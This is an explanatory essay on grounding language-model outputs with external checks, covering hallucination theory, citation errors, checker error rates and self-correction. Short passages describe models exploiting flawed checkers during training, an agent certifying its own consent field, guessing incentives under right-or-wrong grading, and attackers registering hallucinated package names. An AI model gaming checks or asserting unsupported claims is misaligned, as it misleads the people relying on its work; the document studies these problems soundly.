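# Grounding Language-Model Outputs with External Checks

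## What grounding means and what an external check does

A large language model is a program that produces text, much of which refers to things such as files, software packages, journal articles, people and dates. Engineers call an output a *hallucination* when it is plausible but false, or when it refers to something that does not exist. *Grounding* means matching an output's references and claims to something outside the model, such as a file, a registry entry or a source text. An *external check* is a procedure that does this matching, such as running a compiler or searching a library catalogue.

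Suppose a weather service asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it completes a software task; the program around it, which carries out its commands and returns the results, is the *harness*. The service's software reports a wrong daily average temperature whenever a sensor drops out for a few hours. The agent comes back with a repair that has four parts:

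- an edit to the file `src/clean/gaps.py`;
- an import, which is a line that brings in existing code, here `from station.readings import fill_missing`;
- a new package, `seriesmend`, on the list of outside software that the program must download;
- a comment citing a journal paper, as authority for the rule that a straight line drawn across a gap is accurate for gaps of up to six hours.

A competent programmer might have written any of these, but the agent could have invented any of them. The file may be in a different folder, the `readings` module may not contain `fill_missing`, and `seriesmend` or the paper may never have been published. Coding agents make such mistakes in real runs, and the mistakes can be very small. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent importing `env` from a module that offers only `Env`, and another importing `textual.src` in a project where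 the folder path is `src/textual`.

An invented reference looks so much like a real one because of how these models generate text. A model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and uses the text so far to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages in which developers shape these probabilities. In *pretraining*, the model processes an immense collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. In *post-training*, developers refine the model with example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

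An agent can list the weather service's folders, and the listing then becomes part of the text it continues. This makes the right path more probable but doesn't guarantee it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues on statistical grounds that pretraining would leave some errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different plausible title and a different year, and all three answers were wrong.

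### Five properties under one word

People call an output "grounded" to mean any of five things: it is well-formed, what it names exists, what it names is relevant, a source supports it, or it is true. The weather-service repair can have one of these properties and lack the next.

An output is *well-formed* when it obeys the rules of its notation. For the benchmark *Delulu* (2026), researchers had a language model replace real imports with invented ones and gave it `import tensorflowx` as a pattern to follow. The line is valid Python and differs by one letter from an import of the well-known library TensorFlow, but no such package exists. Scholarly references can also be well-formed and made up. A DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly article, has a prefix, a slash and a suffix, and a model reproduces that pattern easily. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that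 a reference's author names, venue and DOI can all be plausible but fictitious.

Something can exist and still be the wrong thing. For example, there may be a package called `seriesmend` that repairs broken episode lists in a television catalogue. Attackers can also exploit invented names. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how they can collect the nonexistent package names that popular models produce most often, then register those names with malicious code inside. A lookup of the name alone will then find the package.

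A citation has *relevance* without *support* when the paper is real and on the right subject but does not contain the claim. For example, the cited article might be a real study of gaps in temperature records but put the limit at three hours, not at the figure claimed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort such mismatches into nine kinds. Some are crude, as when the source reports side effects in 30% of participants and the citing sentence says 50%. Others take careful reading to notice, as when a finding about sentiment analysis on Twitter is presented as a finding about all social media. Liu, Zhou and colleagues point out that searching an index often exposes an invented reference but does not catch these mismatches, because the paper exists as cited.

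The usual definition of when a source supports a sentence comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The statement is still attributable because the hearer can work out his age from the dates. A source can therefore support a statement without containing its exact words. A supported statement can still be false, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

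A claim can have a source and still be false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and in early 2024 published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as "relatively rare" and Google's Gemini was blaming it on blue light. A check of Gemini's claim against a suitable passage in the preprints could well have passed it. At least one of the preprints also stated that the whole paper was made up, so a check of the full text might have caught the problem, but a concealed fraud or an honest mistake would carry no such notice.

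These properties do not always depend on one another. The six-hour rule might be correct even though the agent invented the paper behind it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point formally by treating grounding as a relation between a response and the evidence supplied for it. A model may recall a correct fact from its training that the supplied documents omit, and a grounding test will then mark the correct answer as unsupported. If the documents are wrong, a grounded answer can be wrong too. A grounded output is therefore one whose references exist and whose claims are supported by a source, whether or not those claims are true.

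Industry often uses "grounding" more loosely. IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* uses it to describe fetching documents and adding them to the user's question before the model answers. This is *retrieval*, which changes the model's input but doesn't check its output. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database can still garble an author or a DOI while copying from the search results.

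"Grounding" has an older meaning in philosophy and cognitive science. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how symbols could acquire meaning for the system that manipulates them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more undefined symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière revive the question for language models and distinguish five senses of grounding. The engineering sense is closest to the one they call epistemic, a link between expressions and a store of information. A lookup can establish whether `src/clean/gaps.py` exists, but not whether the model means anything by that path.

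### The definition of an external check

An external check is a function *C*(*y*, *w*) that takes an output *y* and the state of the world *w* at the moment of checking, and returns a verdict, at its simplest accept or reject. No check reads the whole world, so in practice it uses some *reference record*. The record is the project's file tree for the agent's edit, the source code of the `readings` module for the import, and a public registry for the package. The citation needs two records, a bibliographic index to check that the paper exists and the paper's own text to check the six-hour rule.

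Some checks need a third verdict. *Pramana* (2026), a protocol for verifying claims that software agents pass to one another, defines its check as a function that takes a claim and a source and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". If the publisher's website is down, the check should return "unverifiable" for the six-hour rule.

The *w* in the definition includes a date, because a path that exists on Monday may be gone on Tuesday if a colleague renames the folder. Rashkin and colleagues also attach a time to every statement, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" has no fixed meaning without one.

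The *w* also makes the check external. If the verdict depends only on what the model wrote, the function no longer uses *w*, its second argument. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives an example of how easily this happens. A company forbids its agent to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true unless the customer has explicitly consented. A simple lookup of the field can't enforce this rule, because the agent fills in the field and the lookup would only confirm the agent's own claim. A usable check would have to read something that the agent cannot write.

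Saying that work is correct does not check it. To measure how often agents verify their own work, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running tests, compiling the final program, querying a live service and opening a file to inspect it. It does not count statements such as "looks correct" or announcements that the task is complete. A narrow check counts, but only for the property it tests.

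An external check tests one property, stated exactly in its *specification*, and that property can be far from what the user wanted. *VReAct* (2026) distinguishes a *gate*, a fixed piece of program logic such as a set-membership test or a compiler, from a *judge*, a language model that answers a question no gate can answer. A gate is useful because it gives the same verdict every time, but it will pass anything whose fault lies outside its specification. In *Pramana*'s protocol, for example, one kind of claim is an analogy with an optional similarity score. When the score is missing, the check returns "verified" as long as the similarity calculation produced any number at all, so the verdict shows only that the calculation ran.

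### False accepts and false rejects

A check can go wrong in two directions. A *false accept* is a bad output that it lets through, and a *false reject* is a good output that it refuses. Each has a rate:

false accept rate = P(*C* accepts | *y* is bad)

false reject rate = P(*C* rejects | *y* is good)

People easily mistake the share of bad outputs that a check accepts for the share of accepted outputs that are bad. The second share also depends on how many bad outputs there were to begin with.

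"Bad" here means bad as judged by the person who wanted the work done. Suppose `gaps.py` exists but the bug is in a different file. An existence check on the path correctly passes, but the result is still a false accept for the weather service. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, also define errors against the verdict that the designer intended. They add that this intention is a choice, since a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false accept for anyone who cares about the steps.

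A false reject typically occurs when a correct answer is written differently from the answer key. For example, a program that compares answers character by character rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A false accept typically occurs when the tests cover too few cases. If the weather service's only test simulates a one-hour gap, a repair that fails on a five-hour gap will pass. Whether a check produces more false rejects or false accepts depends heavily on how it works. On the same collection of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker that followed fixed rules produced 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts, while a language model used as a checker produced 16.2% false rejects and 33.6% false accepts.

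Designers can make a check favor fewer false alarms or fewer missed errors, most simply by choosing what happens when its result is inconclusive. Shan and colleagues built their detector to let an assumption pass whenever the probe is inconclusive, which avoids needless interruptions to the agent but misses some errors. A hospital would probably want those assumptions flagged instead.

### Where a check can sit

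The same lookup has different effects depending on when it runs, and there are four places to put it.

A check can also run **during generation**, on unfinished text. In *constrained decoding*, software blocks any next token that would break a rule. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) does this for typed programs, blocking any token that would make it impossible to complete the code in a way that satisfies the language's type rules. *PackMonitor* checks package names at the same stage. With a registry's list of names as the constraint, an agent that had begun to write the invented name `seriesmend` could finish only with a name on the list. The package would then be certain to exist, but it might have nothing to do with missing temperatures, because the constraint doesn't determine which real name replaces the invented one.

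An agent's output is often a command, which the harness can check against the workspace before running it. StateMirror, a detector that Shan and colleagues built, identifies the assumptions behind a proposed command (such as that a path exists or a module can be imported) and tests them against the live project. They define a tool call as hallucinated if at least one of these assumptions is false. The agent then receives a warning that identifies the mismatch, and can correct the command before anything runs.

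An external check can run after the model finishes its answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this for questions about European heart-disease guidelines. One model answers from memory, without seeing the guidelines. A cheaper model then splits the answer into separate claims and marks each one supported, refuted or unverifiable, citing a passage for its verdict, and the first model rewrites the answer. The instructions for the initial answer forbid hedging, on the theory that vague wording can let errors get past the verifier. Checking each claim takes a lot of computation, and the splitting and verifying used over 63 million input tokens in the full experiment.

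Checking only at the end works poorly when later work builds on earlier work. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports an experiment in which each agent in a chain passes its text to the next. With no checks, 60.7% of 346 hallucinations survived into the final report. A numerical check at the end of the chain left 58.4%, while the same check after every handoff, with corrections passed along, left 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to timing alone, which seems too strong. No step followed the final check to repair the errors it detected, so the experiment compares late detection with early detection plus correction. A final check followed by a rewrite, as in the cardiology pipeline, might have left considerably fewer hallucinations than 58.4%.

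**A check can serve as a reward during training.** Developers run it on a model's practice answers and reinforce the ones that pass. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a key, and for code, it runs the program against tests. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) extends the idea to factual writing: software retrieves documents related to the answer, and the reward is 1 if they support everything in it and 0 otherwise. Because this happens before anyone uses the model, it changes how likely the model is to invent a paper for the weather service but doesn't verify the particular paper in the comment.

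Errors in the check also do more damage when it is used in training, because training reinforces whatever the check accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on simple arithmetic tasks, in which the checker rewarded incorrect answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model solved 0.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

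## Why training does not by itself make outputs true

The case for checking a model's output against the world starts from an argument about training. It has four premises:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text, whether or not the text is true.
2. For facts that follow no learnable pattern, a model that matches the distribution well must produce some errors.
3. Post-training that grades answers as simply right or wrong rewards a guess over "I don't know".
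4. Some facts, such as which files the weather service's project contains today, were never in the training data.

The argument concludes that answers will reliably match the world only if something with access to the world enforces the match. The first and fourth premises rest on how training works, the second on a theorem, and the third on a short proof about exam scoring. All four face objections, some of which partly succeed.

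### Predicting text and stating facts

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower its *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a passage x. With natural logarithms, a passage given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true, so if people often write a certain false sentence, giving that sentence a high probability lowers the loss.

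*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows that a model can predict text well and still generate many false statements. Its example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat such sentences as fairly likely, because people write many of them. But a program that uses the same probabilities to generate new ones will mostly write falsehoods, since most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

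Truth might still have a statistical advantage. Correct solutions to a problem agree with one another and follow from a few rules, while mistakes vary widely. A model with limited capacity could perhaps store the truth more compactly than the mistakes, and so become more likely to output it.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this idea on small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

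When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. The preference disappeared when Krestnikov trained models on errors that all came from one false rule, applied consistently to every problem of a type. With one exception, scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. The 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6% against that rule, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation.

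This preference is usually measured by comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time, which makes it look much larger. Suppose the right answer to a problem accounts for half of the training examples and four different wrong answers account for an eighth each. A model that copies these frequencies will rate the right answer above any single wrong one, although it gives right and wrong answers equal weight overall. In a head-to-head comparison, the model that scored 59.0% appeared to favor the right answer 87.4% of the time.

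These models are tiny by commercial standards, and mathematics is unusually rule-bound, so the 59% figure does not indicate what a current chatbot would score. The more informative finding is that training seems to favour what is regular. This helps with arithmetic, where the truth is regular, but helps little against a misconception that people repeat in a consistent form. It helps hardly at all with the package name `seriesmend`, because no rule determines which plausible names somebody has registered.

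### Why a well-fitted model must sometimes be wrong

The second premise is about such facts, which follow no rule. Kalai and colleagues prove the premise by relating the task of writing valid text to the easier task of recognising it.

The set of all plausible outputs consists of valid outputs, *V*, and errors, *E*. Suppose the training text contains only valid outputs, an assumption that favors the model. In a test called *Is-It-Valid*, the task is to label each item as valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

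Any language model can take this test. The tester looks up the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to an item, labels the item valid if the probability is above 1/|*E*|, and labels it an error otherwise. (|*E*| is the number of possible errors, so the cut-off is the probability that each error would have if they shared all of it equally.) Write err_iiv for the fraction of test items that this procedure gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Then

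err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong outputs than right ones. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Let *A* be the set of outputs above the cut-off. Then δ is the absolute difference between the share of the model's output that falls in *A* and the share of real text that does.

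The proof takes the two kinds of test mistake separately.

- **The procedure accepts an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. But an accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it turns up in the test.
- **The procedure rejects valid text.** Suppose the rejected text makes up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also places 10% of its own probability below the cut-off. The valid outputs down there can absorb at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that 10%, because each of them has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The remainder has to fall on errors.

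In both cases the rate of generated errors is at least twice the rate of test mistakes, apart from the two small corrections.

The bound is uninformative when δ is large, but cross-entropy, the same objective that makes a model a good predictor, also pushes δ toward zero. Suppose a model places 70% of its probability on outputs in *A*, while only 60% of real text falls there. Multiplying the probabilities in *A* by a factor *s* slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 is exactly p̂(*A*) − p(*A*), here 0.10, and its absolute value is δ. As long as the slope is not zero, a small change in *s* can lower the loss, and training tends to find this improvement if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

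### The singleton rate and the birthday example

Calculating a number from the bound requires knowing how hard the validity test is. Kalai and colleagues work this out for *arbitrary facts*, where each question has one right answer and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. Birthdays come close to this, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's.

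The calculation uses the *singleton rate*, sr. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, and sr is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Suppose ten training examples consist of six statements of Einstein's birthday, two of a local politician's, and one each for two people who appear only in obituaries. The last two are singletons, so sr is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

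The share of singletons indicates how much the data are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we delete one of the ten examples at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact disappears from the data, because that is the chance that it was a singleton. A new example from the same source should have roughly the same chance of being about someone the data never covered. The unavoidable errors are mostly about these unseen people, because a model can memorise a birthday that appears only once.

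With at least 99% probability, any training method that produces a model from *N* examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, there are 100 million training examples, and calibration is perfect.

- Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The second term is therefore 2/364, or 0.0055.
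- The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42 and its square root is 10,000, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146.
- δ is 0.

This leaves 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18. At least about 18% of the model's responses to birthday questions will be wrong, even though every birthday in its training data was correct.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated method that memorises every answer it has seen and, for people it has not seen, either abstains or picks a date at random, in the same proportions as the training data. With the numbers above, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. The lower bound is weaker with less data. For 100,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.33, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

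Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of the theorem for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. They also pointed out that the theorem doesn't explain invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Authors, universities and indexes all publicise new articles, so most references should appear in the training data many times, and their singleton rate should be low.

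*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, suggests that the model's form may be to blame for errors. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training text. An old-fashioned *trigram* model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, shows how a poor form forces errors. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Its prediction depends only on "out of", so "her mind" must have the same probability in both sentences, and so must "his mind". On average it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

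The weather service's agent invented a citation. Under this explanation, no statistical law would have made the agent get the citation wrong if the paper had been real and widely cited. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it can make sense for a model to consult a database of facts while generating text, even when the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

The more basic objection to the second premise is that it covers only calibrated *base models*, meaning models fresh from pretraining, which people rarely use. Kalai and colleagues accept the point and reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a list of questions and answers, and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. By the theorem, its δ would have to be large, which makes it a bad model of text, but post-training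 doesn't have to produce a good one. So the second premise explains where the errors come from, but not why they survive post-training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The proposed explanation is the way developers score models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a model has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday, guessing a date earns an expected 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns 0. Whatever the question and however uncertain the model is, some answer has a positive chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response.

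Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its scale could still place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which grades models' repairs to real software by running tests. If the weather service's bug were a SWE-bench problem, an agent that submitted a doubtful repair could earn a point, but one that reported that it could not find the cause would earn none.

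The effect on rankings can be large. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored per 100 questions with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
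| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also made more than three times as many errors. Its advantage in accuracy came from guessing. When the instructions said that only correct answers would count and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% correct, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a *confidence target*. The question tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

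*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The first version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case. That would put the break-even point at two-thirds, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.)

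Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on four leading models of early 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know". All four models scored worse under ordinary scoring. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61% because some of the discarded answers had been right. The same method improved every model's score when there was a stated penalty of 1 point per error, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

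Stating the penalty did not solve the problem. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have scored higher by never answering. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

This evidence does not fully support the premise as stated. The proof concerns a test-taker that maximises its score, and the survey covers public benchmarks, but neither shows what rewards developers use in post-training. Kalai and colleagues plausibly assert, but do not document, that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and algorithms. GPT-5-mini's results show that post-training can yield a model that declines most of the questions it would get wrong. Right-or-wrong grading is better understood as a pressure toward guessing that developers can resist, though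 their models will rank somewhat lower.

Giving the model a search engine does not remove that pressure. Search reduces hallucinations by supplying facts the model lacks, but Kalai and colleagues point out that their result on abstention holds for any language model, with or without search. Suppose the weather service's agent searches for a paper on the six-hour rule and finds nothing. If graders give zero for "no source found", a plausible reference with even a small chance of passing still has a higher expected score. Search also does not help when the mistake is a miscalculation. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", although counting the letters is enough to get the correct answer, 1.

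### Facts that were never in the data

The fourth premise doesn't need a theorem, because pretraining data leaves out private information and anything that changes after the training cutoff. The weather service's code may be private, for example, and a colleague may have renamed a folder this morning. Kalai and Vempala list outdated training data as a recognised cause of hallucination. They treat it separately from the cause they prove, because their theorem assumes an unchanging world.

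Patterns in the training data help a little. Many Python projects keep their code in a folder called `src`, so `src/clean/gaps.py` is a sensible guess and might often be right. But two projects can follow the same conventions even though only one contains that file, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them. Without access to the project, a model can only guess the path or abstain, and better training only improves its guesses.

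An agent can list a folder to find out which files it contains, but it is then relying on an external check rather than on training alone. Once the listing is in the model's context, a wrong file path is also a different kind of error. Kalai and Vempala separate *open-domain* hallucinations, which conflict with facts in general, from *closed-domain* ones, which conflict with a document the model has been given. They see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, because anyone who can verify outputs against the document can discard those that fail. How well this works depends on how hard the comparison is. Matching a file path to a listing is trivial, but deciding whether a long article supports a sentence about it is much harder.

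### Whether training ties words to the world

Some philosophers would object that this argument underrates training. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a language model's internal states can genuinely refer to things in the world, even if the model has never had a camera or a body. According to Kelly's summary in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, they think this link has two parts. The states carry information about things through a causal chain, since those things influenced what people wrote, and the states have a history of being shaped by selection to track those things.

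Even if this is correct, a sentence can refer to someone and still be false. A person who says that Einstein was born in May is referring to Einstein and is wrong about him. The sentence could not be false about Einstein unless it referred to him. Similarly, a model whose word "Kalai" refers to Adam Kalai can still give the wrong birthday for him.

Kelly argues that training leaves out the link between a citation and what the cited work contains. Training preserves patterns that recur across many texts, so a model learns when phrases like "Smith (2019) shows that" appear and what usually follows them, but what Smith's paper showed is a fact about one text. A scholar who cites the paper has ideally read it and can trace the claim back to it, whereas the model produces the name because it suits the context. On this view, a larger model writes more convincing citations by the same process, and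 retrieval helps only because it adds a separate mechanism that locates real documents.

Kelly infers this from how training works, without measurements, and part of the inference is too strong. A model can memorise something that appeared only once in its training data, as the calibrated method behind the 20.1% figure does with birthdays. The findings of a famous paper also recur in thousands of other texts, so a model may well state them correctly. Kelly allows for this by distinguishing accurate outputs from grounded ones. An output is "grounded" in Kelly's sense if the process that produced the claim used the evidence, which is stricter than matching the claim to a source afterwards. The rest of the inference is still useful, because when a model recalls a correct finding from training, it gives the reader no trail back to the source, and the finding looks the same on the page as an invented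 one.

### When the check moves into training

Developers can also use an external check as the reward in training, a method called reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. This seems to contradict the claim that training does not ensure that outputs match the world, since the reward depends on whether the output works.

But the correspondence comes from the tests. A test suite that runs the code is an external check, and using it in training does not make it part of the model. It also checks only the outputs produced during training. When the finished model writes an import for the weather service, nobody has yet run that import. Training has made a correct import more likely, but how much more likely depends on how well the tests represented the real task and whether the model learned to exploit their flaws, a problem that a later section examines.

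Rewards of this kind can also bring back the incentive to guess. If a model receives 1 for code that passes and 0 for anything else, it gets the same reward for reporting "I could not find the bug" as for submitting broken code, so a speculative repair has a higher expected reward than the report. A developer could fix this by penalizing failed attempts, as a confidence target does.

### Whether better models remove the problem

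Models have improved a great deal, so perhaps errors will soon be rare enough to ignore. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, offers some evidence. It tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models are tested both on single attempts and on whether they stay right across repeated attempts and variants.

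The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across attempts and variants. All five could solve every question family at least once when given several attempts, so they had the ability but did not apply it every time.

Small error rates add up in the same way in longer work. If a model is right 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and fifty in a row about 22% of the time. A coding agent may take fifty steps to fix one bug, so 97% accuracy on single questions can be a poor guide to how well it will do on a long task. The comparison is rough, because an agent can notice and repair some of its mistakes. The next section covers how well a model can do this unaided.

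The benchmark is indirect evidence about invented files and packages. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still write import statements very reliably. The models also worked without tools. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the set overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Counts of invented package names in code from recent models are more direct evidence about coding agents, and belong in the discussion of package registries.

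Even a much better model would make some errors if it always answered. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues observe that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer, however large the model and however well it searches and reasons. One example is the birthday of someone who never made it public. A better model could recognise such questions and decline to answer them.

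### "Does not guarantee" and "cannot produce"

The evidence supports the claim that training does not guarantee true outputs, but not the claim that training cannot produce them. People often confuse the two.

Training does produce many true outputs. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which appear often in the training data. The theorem predicts no minimum error for these facts because their singleton rate is near zero. Better training also removes some weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, spells out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counts one D, a task DeepSeek-V3 failed. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure would avoid most hallucinations without an external check, but it would leave many questions unanswered.

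Language models can produce true outputs, but training supplies at best a good probability that any single output is right. The weather service's agent may be right about `src/clean/gaps.py` 97 times in 100, and a listing of the folder will show whether it is right this time. Someone who can accept "I don't know" may need fewer checks, but someone who needs an answer about the current state of a particular project needs something that reads the project, either before or after the model answers.

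## Whether a model can check its own output

Instead of using the folder listing, the weather service could ask the agent whether it is sure, or have a different model review the repair. Both options take little effort, and neither needs access to the project. Whether they can replace an external check depends on how much the mistakes in the review differ from those in the repair.

### Independence

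Suppose 10% of the agent's repairs are bad and a reviewer accepts 95% of the good ones. If the reviewer accepts only 10% of the bad ones, about 1.2% of the accepted repairs will be bad. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent and accepts 95% of the bad ones too, 10% of the accepted repairs will be bad, which is no better than having no review.

A check is *independent* of the generator to the extent that they don't fail on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same list of claims. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both of them accept this share of the false claims:

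*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of the false claims, so their disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. At a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and disagreement exposes about half of the better model's errors. At 0.69, the highest correlation these error rates allow, both accept 5% and disagreement exposes none of them, even though each model's error rate is unchanged.

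When an agent relies on memory to review a file path it wrote, it uses the same learned probabilities that produced the path. A folder listing can also be wrong, for example if it is out of date, but its errors don't depend on which paths look plausible to a language model.

### Self-correction without outside help

Several early papers reported large gains from asking a model to criticise and revise its own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of those gains came from the answer key, because the earlier researchers had stopped the revisions as soon as the answer matched it. Huang, Chen and colleagues used three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again in light of the review.

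When a model reviews its answers with an answer key, the key can only help, because it stops the model from replacing a correct answer and gives it another try at a wrong one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, two rounds of review lowered its accuracy to 89.0%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key but fell to 41.8% without it.

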